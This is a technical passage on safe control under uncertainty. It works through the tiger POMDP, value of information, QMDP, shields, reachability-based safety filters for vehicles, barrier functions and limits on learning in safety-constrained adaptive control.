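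The option to leave also matters. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening to 65%, their agent waited for a lead of five before opening a door, since it had no way to stop playing. In the version with an exit, reaching that lead would take about 15 sounds on average, and opening a door would then be worth only 5.2. No other lead makes listening worthwhile either, so the agent should leave at once. A one-step calculation gives the right answer here but the wrong one at 85%, and the agent has to work through longer plans to tell which case it is in.

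### The value of information

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) treats the worth of an observation as a quantity that a decision-maker can calculate before paying for it. Let u(s, a) be the payoff of action a in state s. With belief b, the best the agent can expect from choosing now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

Let P(o) be the probability of observation o, and let bₒ be the belief after it. Before any charge for observing, the value of information is

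VOI = Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) − V(b)

This value cannot be negative, because the agent can always ignore the observation and take the action that was best before. On average, that action does as well as it would have without observing, and switching to a better one after some observations can only help. The value is zero if the same action is best after every possible observation. The first sound in the tiger problem therefore has zero value, because walking away is best whichever sound the agent hears.

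Several observations can be worth more than the sum of their separate values because of the shape of V, which is zero while p lies between 1/11 and 10/11 and rises steeply outside that range. One sound moves p from 0.5 to 0.15 or 0.85, where V is still zero, but two agreeing sounds move p out of the range. After the first sound, even a one-step calculation values the next at 4.975. The same calculation values the first sound at zero, so an agent that relies on it never starts listening.

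Some observations are better than others whatever the decision. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, the statistician David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if using it leads to decisions at least as good in every decision problem. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when adding random errors to the better experiment's results can reproduce the worse one. For example, randomly reversing 2/7 of the reports from an 85% accurate ear makes them 65% accurate, so a 65% accurate ear can never be the more valuable of the two.

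Many pairs of experiments have no such order. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with only two possible states the comparison depends on the two kinds of error. For example, a device might always report "left" when the tiger is on the left, but also do so half the time when it is on the right. It is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15% for the ear. But when it reports "right", the tiger is certain to be there, so the agent can safely open the left door. The device reports "right" a quarter of the time, so one report from it is worth 2.5, while one sound from the ear is worth nothing. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were only 10, the ear would be worth more. Before an irreversible choice, a sensor that can rule out the disaster may be worth more than one that is right more often.

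The proof that information never has negative value assumes that the agent can ignore the observation, has the same actions available afterwards, and has the right probabilities. It also assumes that no one else changes their behaviour because the agent observed. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its hearing is 99% accurate, and gets one free sound before it has to choose. It opens the indicated door because it expects to earn 8.9, but the true expected value is −6.5. Without the sound, it would have walked away and earned 0.

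### QMDP and the agent that waits forever

Since exact planning over beliefs is expensive, many systems approximate it. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced one of the simplest methods, QMDP. The designer first solves the much easier problem in which the agent sees the state. This gives a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The agent then averages the scores over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

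Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

The controller receives a belief, so it accounts for present uncertainty. But *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that the average is correct only if all uncertainty disappears after one step. The average is therefore an upper bound on what the agent can achieve.

An agent that knew the tiger's position would open the correct door and earn 10, so QMDP gives listening a score of −1 + 10 = 9. Walking away scores 0 and opening scores 10 − 110r, so the agent listens until r falls below 1/110, or about 0.9%. This means waiting for a lead of three before opening, which happens to be the best plan. QMDP produces this plan without giving the sounds any value, because it assumes the agent will know the tiger's position after the next step whatever it does.

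Adding a free "wait" action, which reveals nothing, exposes the error. Waiting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and listening still scores 9, so the agent waits. Its belief doesn't change, so it makes the same calculation at every step and waits forever, always expecting to know the tiger's location one step later. Discounting future rewards doesn't help, because it lowers the scores for waiting and listening by the same amount.

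*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as incidental. QMDP can still work well when ordinary movement also produces useful observations. It is a poor choice when the agent must give up reward to get information but can delay without penalty.

### A limit on risk instead of a penalty

All these results depend on the penalty of 100, but a designer may be unable to justify any particular number for a disaster. The designer can instead use a *chance-constrained POMDP*, which maximizes expected reward among policies that keep the probability of a forbidden event below a limit. Suppose meeting the tiger earns nothing. Without a limit, the agent does best by listening once and then opening a door. It earns 7.5 on average and meets the tiger 15% of the time. If the risk when it opens a door must be below 1%, it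 has to keep listening until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. A lead of two leaves a risk of 3.0%, and a lead of three leaves 0.55%. The extra listening reduces its average earnings to 5.7.

The limit therefore determines how much the agent listens, even though the objective does not reward information. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, make the same point about robots that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe areas. A robot that is too unsure of its position cannot confirm that it has arrived or guarantee that it will stay safe, so the task itself requires it to gather information. In their hardware experiments, a robot that did not know its starting position located itself by detecting when it hit the walls.

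Vahs and colleagues divide the work among three components. One steers towards the goal, another reduces uncertainty, and a third filters the resulting commands for safety. This differs from the estimate-then-act design because the safety filter and the information-gathering component both use the belief. They trained the information-gathering component to plan beyond the next step using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and reward. They note that earlier methods that maximised only the next reduction in uncertainty could get stuck.

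It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole run or to each moment. If the 1% applies to the whole run, the agent can decide at random, before it starts, to settle for a lead of two in 18% of runs and wait for a lead of three in the rest. Its overall chance of meeting the tiger is then 1% and its average earnings rise to about 5.9, but in the runs where it settles for a lead of two, it knowingly opens a door at a risk of 3.0%. If the limit applies to each moment, small risks can still add up over many steps, as they did when the controller of the unknown-sign machine explored with random noise. According to Vahs and colleagues, earlier safety filters for beliefs limited risk only at each moment, while their own filter bounds it over a finite period.

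### Shields that act on beliefs

A *shield* is a safety filter that designers compute from a model of the environment and a list of forbidden states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields that use only the *support* of the belief, meaning the set of states that are still possible. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still meet the specification with certainty from every support that could follow. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. An agent using the shield can explore without ever entering a forbidden state.

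In the tiger problem, a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe never lets the agent open a door, because both positions of the tiger remain possible however many sounds the agent hears. The shield treats a 50% risk the same as a risk of one in a million.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the probabilities as well. They start from a shield for known states and allow an action if this shield would accept it with at least some threshold probability. Since designers must estimate a sensor's error rates from limited data, they replace each rate with an interval and require the action to meet the threshold under every belief consistent with those intervals. Suppose the tiger agent knows only that its hearing is between 80% and 90% accurate. After three agreeing sounds the risk may be as high as 1.5%, so a 1% limit now requires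 a fourth, which lowers the worst case to 0.4%.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on simulated tasks, using the threshold that gave each one the fewest failures. In one task, an aircraft taxied along a runway using a neural network's reading of camera images. The support-based shield found no safe starting point and blocked almost every run from the first step. A shield with a single belief, based on the average error rates, failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck, with every action blocked, in 15.5%. The interval method reduced failures to 25.5% but got stuck in 21.5%. In a grid world where 50 states produced only three different observations, the interval method failed in 6% of runs and got stuck in 80%, compared with 16% and 52% for the single belief.

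These failure rates are far too high for a real aircraft. The formal guarantee is also weak over long runs, since a 95% threshold at each step guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. The tiger agent can always listen again or leave, so its shield never has to block every action. A shield does not add such an option to a task that lacks one, and it does not plan ahead to gather the information that would make a blocked action acceptable.

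Allowing some risk makes shielding harder even when the agent sees the state. A classical shield can guarantee safety and still permit every action from which safety remains possible. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can keep both strong guarantees once a small probability of harm is acceptable. The tiger problem suggests why. A shield that checks each door opening separately against a 1% limit will always allow one after a lead of three, but over ten rounds the chance of meeting the tiger at least once is 5.3%. To keep that chance below 1%, the shield would have to block some openings that are acceptable on their own.

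### How hard it is to compute a safe policy

The tiger problem is easy because the agent's belief is a single number. In general, even deciding whether some policy can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, a known result restated in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). It is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no fast general method is known.

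Deciding whether an agent can avoid forbidden states forever with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, a classical result that *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) restates. In the worst case, computing time must grow exponentially with the size of the model. One source of the difficulty is the number of possible supports, which exceeds a million with only 20 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this growth by combining smaller shields that each handle supports of bounded size.

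Fijalkow and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether the best chance of eventually reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. Algorithms can, however, always approximate the best chance of staying safe forever. *Revelations* (2024) adds that if policies can bring the probability of staying safe as close to one as desired, then some policy achieves exactly one. This isn't true of reaching a goal. In the tiger problem, the agent can listen long enough to make its chance of finding the reward as close to one as it likes, but it can never be certain.

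Some important special cases are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates the chance of reaching a target whenever the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent in such a problem knows the state, it never loses track of it. The one-shot tiger problem meets this condition because the tiger stays where it is. So does the problem of acting in one of several known environments without knowing which.

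Designers can also restrict the policy instead of the problem. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers policies that may use only a fixed amount of memory. It shows that deciding whether such policies can bring the chance of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to one is NP-complete. Good policies may still be hard to find, but a proposed one is quick to check. In the tiger problem, the restriction doesn't rule out the best plan, which only has to remember which side the tiger has been heard on more often, and by how many times.

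## A vehicle that locates itself by a beacon: safety filters that run on an estimate

Unlike the tiger agent, a moving vehicle cannot always put off its decision, and a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. The vehicle's safety filter has to step in while braking or turning can still prevent the collision. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a standard method for working out when the filter must act, but it assumes that the controller knows the vehicle's exact state, and a vehicle that locates itself by a beacon has only an estimate.

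### When a collision becomes unavoidable

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so if it is closer than that, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

Reachability analysis finds all such states, including for vehicles that can steer and that face disturbances such as wind. The designer first defines the *failure set*, such as all positions inside an obstacle, and a function l(x) that gives the distance from state x to that set. The computer then calculates

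V(x) = the smallest l along the path from x, with the best control against the worst disturbance

If V(x) is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a collision whatever the controller does. These states form the *unsafe set*, which contains the failure set and is usually much larger. The filter lets every command through while V is clearly positive. When V comes close to zero, the filter replaces the command with the one that keeps V as high as possible.

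*Estimation-Aware Reachability*, by Paudel and Borquez, gives two reasons why this filter is unsound when it receives an estimate. One is that the filter may intervene too late. If the car brakes when its estimated distance is 10 metres, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true distance is too short half the time.

The other reason is that the error changes over time. If its standard deviation is 1 metre, a 3-metre margin cuts the chance of braking too late to about 0.1%. If the car then enters fog and the standard deviation grows to 3 metres, the same margin leaves a 16% chance. A margin wide enough for fog would make the car brake needlessly early in clear air.

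### Adding the estimator to the calculation

Paudel and Borquez apply reachability analysis to what the controller has: the parts of the state it knows exactly, its estimate of the rest, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the estimate's errors are in each direction and how they are related. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimate and Σ define a belief, so this filter takes a belief as input.

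The calculation has to predict how the estimate will move, which depends on readings that have not yet arrived. The difference between a reading and its predicted value is called the *innovation*, e. Paudel and Borquez treat it as a second adversary, which can choose the most harmful surprise within a limit:

|eᵢ| ≤ κ √Sᵢᵢ, with S = C Σ Cᵀ + R

Here C describes how the readings depend on the state, R is the covariance of the sensor noise, and S is the covariance of the innovation. The designer chooses κ, the number of standard deviations to guard against.

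They also enlarge the failure set by κ standard deviations of the position error, measured in the direction where that error is largest:

l_new = l(estimated position) − κ √λ

where λ is the variance in that direction. If the uncertainty is zero and stays zero, both changes disappear and the result is the ordinary filter.

For a position in two dimensions, a positive V guarantees that the vehicle is outside the failure set with probability at least 1 − exp(−κ²/2). This bound is 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2.

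Adding the covariance makes the problem much larger. The car in the beacon experiment has three unknowns (two coordinates and a heading), and its belief has nine numbers. The work of computing V on a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Paudel and Borquez trained a neural network to approximate V.

### The beacon experiment

The simulated car moves at a constant speed of 1 metre per second and can only steer. It gets noisy position readings from a beacon and has no sensor for its heading. The noise intensity is 0.01 + 0.01r², where r is the distance from the beacon in metres. Compared with its level at the beacon, the noise is five times as strong at the obstacle, 2 metres away, and 17 times as strong at the goal, 4 metres away. The car starts near the beacon, and its basic controller steers it straight towards the goal, through the obstacle. Its position becomes more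 uncertain as it drives.

Paudel and Borquez ran each method 2,000 times, using the same starting states and noise for every method. The fixed-margin filters enlarge the ordinary unsafe set by a constant distance. The smaller margin matches the uncertainty that the estimator would settle at near the obstacle, and the larger one matches the greatest uncertainty considered. The belief barrier filter, from earlier work by Vahs, Pek and Tumova, checks the current belief and assumes that the next readings will match its predictions.

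| Filter | Runs with a collision | Share of time the filter acted | Total change to the steering (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | – | 0 |
| Ordinary | 61.3% | 19% | 0.98 |
| Belief barrier | 1.2% | 40% | 2.19 |
| Fixed margin, 0.67 m | 0.15% | 29% | 2.71 |
| Fixed margin, 1.47 m | 0% | 49% | 5.25 |
| Estimation-aware | 0% | 29% | 3.34 |

The ordinary filter stepped in too late, when the car was on average 1 metre from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The estimation-aware filter stepped in at 2.1 metres. It changed the steering 36% less than the larger margin did, but 23% more than the smaller one.

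The smaller margin led to collisions in only three of 2,000 runs. If it were as safe as the new filter, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three collisions happened with the smaller margin. A fixed margin is therefore nearly sufficient in this experiment, and it takes a fraction of the computation. But to choose it, the designer had to know where the obstacle was and how uncertain the car would be about its position there. With obstacles at several distances from the beacon, a single margin would be too small for some or larger than necessary for others, whereas the new filter adjusts its margin as the uncertainty changes.

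### Pursuit, and the question of information seeking

Fixed margins did much worse in a pursuit experiment. One vehicle had to avoid another that knew the true positions and always turned in the most dangerous direction. The evader knew their relative heading but had to estimate their relative position. Paudel and Borquez ran each filter 7,500 times at each of three levels of initial uncertainty:

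| Filter | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | 30.4% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Smaller fixed margin | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Larger fixed margin | 7.2% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Belief barrier | 7.7% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

(Collision rates fall with initial uncertainty because the runs with more uncertainty started farther apart.) The fixed margins failed because corrections to the estimate gradually used them up, even when the evader responded as well as it could. The new filter allowed for these corrections in advance, but it was very cautious, intervening in 91% to 100% of runs, compared with about 20% for the ordinary filter. Its unsafe set covered on average 14 to 37 times the area of the ordinary filter's, partly because Paudel and Borquez had deliberately made the sensor noise large.

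In the beacon experiment, steering has a dual effect, because a car closer to the beacon gets better readings. The new filter's calculation includes this effect, so the filter could in principle steer the car towards the beacon to improve the readings. The low collision rate doesn't show that it did, because the filter also prevented most collisions in the pursuit runs, where the evader's movements could not change the covariance. In a third experiment, a simulated quadrotor flew past an obstacle in strong wind, and its flight path had no effect on the estimator's error bound either. The quadrotor collided in 70.8% of runs with the ordinary filter, in 1.55% with the new filter at κ = 2, and in none at κ = 3.

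Larger margins and an allowance for surprises can therefore explain large improvements even if the vehicle never seeks information. A direct test in the beacon experiment would compare the new filter with one that uses the same forecast of uncertainty but cannot change that forecast by steering. If the new filter steered the vehicle closer to the beacon and had fewer collisions, that would be evidence that seeking information helped.

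### Limits of the guarantee

The 98.9% guarantee applies to each moment, not to a whole run. In the pursuit runs with low initial uncertainty, the collision rate over the whole run was 2.5%, more than twice the 1.1% allowed at any one moment. Paudel and Borquez describe a guarantee for whole runs as a next step.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimator's covariance is correct, or at least not too small. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, a margin of three stated standard deviations covers only 1.5 true ones, and the guaranteed probability drops from 98.9% to about 68%. With a beacon, the covariance could easily be too small, because the estimator looks up the noise level at the car's estimated position. If the car is farther from the beacon than estimated, the estimator gives the readings too much weight. The experiments used the same noise model for the simulated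 sensor and the estimator, so they provide little evidence about what happens when that model is wrong.

The neural network adds another source of error. In the pursuit problem, where Paudel and Borquez could check the network against a precise grid calculation, it marked between 4% and 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe.

### Filters that need only an error bound

Many engineers prefer to design the estimator and the safety filter separately. One team builds an estimator and proves that its error never exceeds some bound, and another builds a filter that is safe for every state within that bound of the estimate. The filter then receives a set of possible states, without probabilities.

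Such filters often use a *control barrier function*, a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the desired one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

for some positive constant α. The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the filter starts in the safe region and always satisfies this condition, it never leaves. With an uncertain state, the condition has to hold for every state within the error bound. Dean and colleagues (2020) proposed *measurement-robust* barrier functions of this kind for learned perception modules. If the error bound is correct, the filter can ignore how the perception module works.

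The drawback is that a crude way of covering all the possible states may leave no permitted command. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, show this with a system whose state is a single number. For a command u, the barrier condition takes the form

a(x) u + b(x) ≥ 0

The estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At 1.05, a is about 0.22 and b is about −0.10, so u must be at least 0.48. At 0.95, a is about −0.19 and b is about 0.46, so u can be at most 2.47. Any command between these values is safe for every possible state. But a filter that treats a and b as independent must also allow for the lowest a occurring with the lowest b. No possible state has both, but allowing for this combination rules out every useful command. The measurement-robust condition also fails, because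 it starts from the values at the estimate, where a is zero and the command has no effect.

Tan and colleagues keep each a paired with its own b. They prove that the set of pairs can be replaced with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, without ruling out any safe command. For suitable shapes, a computer can find the best command quickly. In a simulation of a system with a position and a velocity, the measurement-robust filter found no permitted command once the error bound exceeded 0.1, while the new filter stayed safe at every error level tested. Tan and colleagues do not show how to guarantee that a permitted command will exist at later steps.

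The two teams may not be able to work completely independently, because the error bound can depend on the controller. Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* that engineers usually derive such a bound by assuming that the state stays in a known region. This is circular, because the filter needs the bound to keep the state in that region. Ogri and colleagues avoid the circularity with a control law that keeps the state in a somewhat larger region whatever the error bound is. They then calculate the bound for that region and use it to design the filter.

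### Two cars at a crossing

The LQG theorem does not cover hard limits, but Del Vecchio, Malisoff and Verma (2009) proved a separation principle for safety that holds for one class of systems, in *A Separation Principle for a Class of Hybrid Automata*.

The main example is two communicating cars that approach a crossing on different roads. The failure set contains all states in which both cars are in the crossing. The cars always move forward, and their dynamics are *order-preserving*, which means that starting farther ahead, starting faster or accelerating harder never leaves a car farther back later.

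In such a system, the controller needs to consider only two plans. In one, the first car accelerates as hard as possible while the second brakes, and in the other they swap roles. If both plans lead to a collision, so does every other combination of commands. If the state is uncertain, the controller applies the same rule to the set of possible states, checking whether the same plan is safe for every one of them. The estimator only has to track the lowest and highest possible values of each position and speed, and computation grows in proportion to the number of variables.

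In a simplified version, each car can choose any speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, the crossing is 50 metres long, and each car is about 100 metres from it. If both distances are accurate to within 10 metres, the second car can safely cross before the first by driving at 20 metres per second while the first drives at 10. At worst, the second car starts 110 metres away and leaves the crossing after 8 seconds, while the first starts 90 metres away and arrives after 9. If the distances are accurate only to within 20 metres, the second car may leave after 8.5 seconds and the first may arrive after 8. Letting the first car cross first has the same problem, so neither plan is safe for all the possible states.

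Yet the cars may be able to avoid a collision. Suppose both drive at 10 metres per second for one second and then receive exact readings. Whatever those readings are, one of the two plans will then be safe. The theorem does not cover this option because, under its definition, a set of states is safe only if a single sequence of commands, fixed in advance, works for every state in it. It proves that estimation and control can be separated when safety must not depend on future readings. If the cars have time to wait for better information, they may be safe in situations that the theorem excludes.

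Later work made the approach more practical. In *Computational Tools for the Safety Control*, Hafner and Del Vecchio (2011) added disturbances and tested their algorithms on a model roundabout. They also stress that the general problem, without order-preserving dynamics, is prohibitively hard. *Safety Control of Positive Monotone Systems with Bounded Uncertainties* (2016) shows that some order-preserving systems can stay safe without state measurements.

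### Planning for the loss of a sensor

A plan that does not depend on future readings is also useful if a sensor might fail. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, give the example of a car approaching a cat. The car could plan to steer through a place where the cat might be, relying on its camera to show in time whether the cat is there. If the camera fails partway through, that plan is no longer safe.

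Laine and colleagues compute the states from which the car could stay safe even if it immediately lost sight of the obstacle. They first work out everywhere the obstacle could go from its last known position, a region that grows with time, and then find the states from which the car can stay out of that region. While the car can detect the obstacle, it may drive normally within these states. If the sensor fails, the car switches to an evasive manoeuvre computed in advance, and it can resume normal driving when the sensor recovers.

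The result is less restrictive than keeping out of every place the obstacle could reach. In the paper's example, two cars drive towards each other, and one starts inside the region the other could reach within five seconds but is still safe because it can get out of the way in time. The method assumes the car detects the loss immediately. A perception system that keeps reporting a wrong position with confidence would not trigger the manoeuvre.

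### Separate controllers for the goal, information and safety

Vahs and colleagues' three-part controller also gathers the information a robot needs to finish its task. It represents the belief as thousands of possible states called *particles*.

The first component receives only an estimate, the average of the particles, and steers that estimate towards the goal. The second gathers information and measures uncertainty by the radius of a circle around the average that contains the true position with, for example, 99% probability. Vahs and colleagues trained a function W that shows how far the robot still is from having a small enough circle. While the circle is too large, this component considers the commands that lower W by a required amount on average and picks the one closest to the first component's choice. The robot can therefore favour probes that lie on its way. The third component,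 a safety filter, excludes the riskiest 1% of particles and finds the closest command that satisfies a barrier condition for all the others.

Vahs and colleagues tested what happens without each component in two simulated tasks, with 100 runs each. In the first, a robot on a line doesn't know where it starts, and it gets the most accurate readings right at the edge of the forbidden area. In the second, a robot on a plane can measure only its distance from an antenna. In both tasks, the robot has to move away from the goal to learn where it is.

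| Components | Line: reached goal / stayed safe / both | Antenna: reached goal / stayed safe / both |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 51% / 100% / 51% | 53% / 37% / 33% |
| Goal and safety | 51% / 100% / 51% | 5% / 98% / 5% |
| Goal and information | 100% / 3% / 3% | 97% / 41% / 40% |
| All three | 99% / 100% / 99% | 95% / 98% / 95% |

Unlike the beacon experiment, this comparison isolates the effect of information gathering. In the antenna task, the safety filter without information gathering kept the robot safe but nearly always prevented it from reaching the goal. Information gathering without the filter was disastrous on the line, because the robot entered the forbidden area to get better readings.

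The best of the general-purpose POMDP planners tested succeeded in 56% of runs on the line and in none of the antenna runs. The comparison is not entirely even, since these planners limit expected cost instead of the probability of harm. Their results also show why different components may need to run at different speeds. Shortening one planner's steps on the line from one second to a tenth of a second raised the share of runs that stayed safe from 35% to 79%, but lowered the share that reached the goal from 90% to 66%. In the hardware tests, Vahs and colleagues updated the information-gathering command ten times a second and the safety filter 50 times a second.

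The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It applies to each interval between readings, so a limit of 99% guarantees only about a 60% probability of staying safe over 50 intervals. In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and Vahs and colleagues had to lower the limit to 90% because the robot would not have moved otherwise. Over the 50 readings in a ten-second run, this guarantees only a 0.5% probability of staying safe, although the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs with the more cautious settings. When they let it gather information more slowly, its average path shortened from about 7.2 to 4.2 metres, but it stayed safe in only 88% of runs.

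The components can also block one another. In one run, the robot bumped into a wall and could then have been in either of two separate areas. The command that led towards the goal would have taken many of the particles through the forbidden area, so the safety filter stopped it, and the robot stood still. W also stopped falling, which let the controller detect the problem. After a second without progress, the controller switched to the command that would lower W fastest, and the robot got free and reached the goal. Vahs and colleagues do not guarantee that this switch will resolve every such conflict.

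## A device with limited thermal margin: when safe experiments teach too little

The robot that located itself by touch could bump into walls as often as it needed to. Other systems limit how much a controller can experiment, because every informative action permanently uses up part of a safety margin. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks whether a controller can learn enough about such a system before it has to act on what it knows.

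The simplest example is a device that runs for T rounds. In each round the controller picks a command u between 0 and a maximum U, and earns a reward equal to u. The command also uses up thermal margin d:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − θ uₜ²

The device becomes unsafe if d falls below zero. After each command the controller receives a noisy reading of θu:

yₜ = θ uₜ + noise

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A healthy device has θ = 0, so it never loses margin and its readings are pure noise. A worn device has a known θ above zero. The controller is not told which device it has, and its probability of ever breaking the limit must stay below a small number η in either case.

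Suppose a worn device has θ = 1, the starting margin d₀ is 1, σ is 0.5, the largest command is 1 and the device runs for 1,000 rounds. A controller that knew the device was healthy would give the full command every time and earn 1,000. On a worn device, the squares of the commands may add up to at most d₀/θ = 1, so the best plan is to give the same command of about 0.032 in every round, for a total of 31.6. A controller that doesn't know which kind of device it has can always follow this plan, which is safe for both. To earn much more from a healthy device, it has to find out that the device is healthy.

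### Evidence that comes too late

The commitment is the first command that takes the sum of squares above 1. Before it, the controller can still keep a worn device safe by giving no more commands. That command overheats a worn device, and nothing done afterwards can help. In other systems the damage may come after the commitment, as when the car is too close to the wall to stop but has not yet hit it.

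The controller has to choose the committing command before it sees the resulting reading. Running at full power for 25 rounds would distinguish the two devices almost perfectly, but a worn device would overheat in the second round. If we analyzed the whole run, we would count all 25 readings as evidence, although 24 of them come too late to justify the decision.

Saligrama therefore ends the record at the commitment, including the committing command but not its result. *Precommitment information* is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that any safe controller can produce between the records of the two devices. This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a record is on a healthy device than on a worn one. The average is taken over records from a healthy device. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, and 2 nats correspond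 to a likelihood ratio of about 7.

For a single command, the two possible readings have the same Gaussian spread and means that differ by θu, so the divergence is θ²u²/(2σ²). Before the commitment the squares of the commands add up to at most d₀/θ. The total is therefore at most

I = θ²/(2σ²) × d₀/θ = θ d₀/(2σ²)

With the numbers above, this is 2 nats. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so a longer run gives the controller no more evidence. Waiting provides no information, because both devices produce the same noise when the command is zero. Dividing the margin among many small commands does not help either, since information and wear both grow with the square of the command. If wear grew with the fourth power instead, the controller could give 1,000 commands of about 0.18 and collect 63 nats.

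The controller needs far more than 2 nats. Saligrama usually sets the allowed risk η to 1/T², which is one in a million for T = 1,000 rounds. To commit at that risk, the controller needs a record about a million times as likely on a healthy device as on a worn one, which takes about log T² = 2 log T ≈ 13.8 nats.

Once the controller has used up the whole margin of a worn device, its combined readings separate a healthy device from a worn one by only two standard deviations. To keep the risk at one in a million, it may commit only if the result lies at least 4.75 standard deviations below the average for a worn device. A healthy device gives such a result about 0.3% of the time, so in the other 99.7% of runs with a healthy device the controller has to stay within the cautious plan.

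This resembles turn-off, but here the safety limit forbids the usual remedy, a larger input.

### How much the controller must lose

The general theorem compares two errors. The controller can fail to commit when the device is healthy, or it can commit when the device is worn. A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, states that the probabilities of these errors add up to at least ½e^(−I) for any decision rule based on a record with I nats of information. Safety limits the probability of committing on a worn device to some α. The probability of failing to commit on a healthy device is then at least ½e^(−I) − α, and each such failure costs the controller whatever it could have earned only by committing. In one formula:

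regret ≥ G (½ e^(−I) − α) − ζ

Regret is measured against a safe controller that knows the device. G is the part of that controller's reward that requires commitment, and ζ is a small correction for rewards earned in runs that break the limit. In words, a controller that cannot gather enough information before committing must lose a fixed share of what an informed controller would gain by committing.

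In the example, α is at most one in a million and G is 1,000 − 31.6, or about 968. The formula gives a loss of at least ½e^(−2)G, or about 7% of G, apart from terms that vanish as T grows. The bound stays positive until the available information reaches 2 log T − log 2, or about 13.1 nats.

This version is convenient but loose. The exact version of the theorem determines which pairs of error probabilities are compatible with I nats, and it gives much larger losses. The table compares both versions with the best possible test for this device, at two levels of allowed risk.

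| Allowed risk on a worn device | Simple formula | Exact theorem | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 7% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 6% | 42% | 63% |

The entries are the minimum shares of G that the controller loses on a healthy device. A designer who accepts a 1% risk of overheating a worn device can therefore recover at most 37% of the gap. With a limit of 1/T², longer runs raise the minimum loss, because the required evidence grows while the available evidence does not. At a million rounds, the loss is at least 92% by the exact theorem.

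Regret grows in proportion to T in this example because G does. This does not contradict the results on simple exploration of unknown linear systems, where regret grows only like √T. Saligrama points out that many analyses of adaptive control assume that safe operation keeps producing informative data, and therefore that the controller can learn. The theorem covers any controller that uses only past data, including one that receives the full belief, so a better estimator cannot remove the loss.

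The loss is less serious if even the better device wears out. Suppose θ is either 0.25 or 1. An informed controller could then earn 63 on the better device instead of 31.6. The uninformed controller still loses a fixed share of this gap, but the gap grows only like √T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Saligrama also proves the result for a problem close to LQG in which the controller reads the state exactly. Two inputs can cancel a known push that keeps changing direction. One of them uses up a hidden margin at a rate equal to the square of the input, and the controller is not told which. A controller that was told would rely on the other input. A controller that has to be safe in both cases can use neither for long, so its regret grows in proportion to T if the penalty on inputs is small enough. Exact readings of the state do not help, because they contain no information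 about the margin.

The theorem assumes a risk limit that holds for every device the controller might have. Its conclusion may not hold if the rule instead allows some total amount of violation over the run. Saligrama cites earlier results for a simpler learning problem, in which such an allowance permits exactly the experiments that a strict limit forbids.

### Changing the experiment

If the margin recovers by an amount b in each round, the controller can keep using that much per round on experiments. In the running example, b = 0.01 raises the information available over 1,000 rounds from 2 to 22 nats. The evidence reaches the required 13.8 nats after about 590 rounds, during which a healthy device runs at only a tenth of full power. With b = 0.1, reaching 13.8 nats takes about 60 rounds.

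A sensor that reads the remaining margin d instead of θu, with the same noise as before, can help even more. The controller gives one command of 0.71, which uses up half of a worn device's margin and none of a healthy device's, and then waits. The difference of 0.5 between the two margins persists, so each new reading adds half a nat, and about 28 rounds of waiting are enough. A healthy device loses only about 3% of its reward in that time, whereas with the original sensor the controller would almost never learn that the device was healthy. A person could also provide information by inspecting the device without using up any margin.

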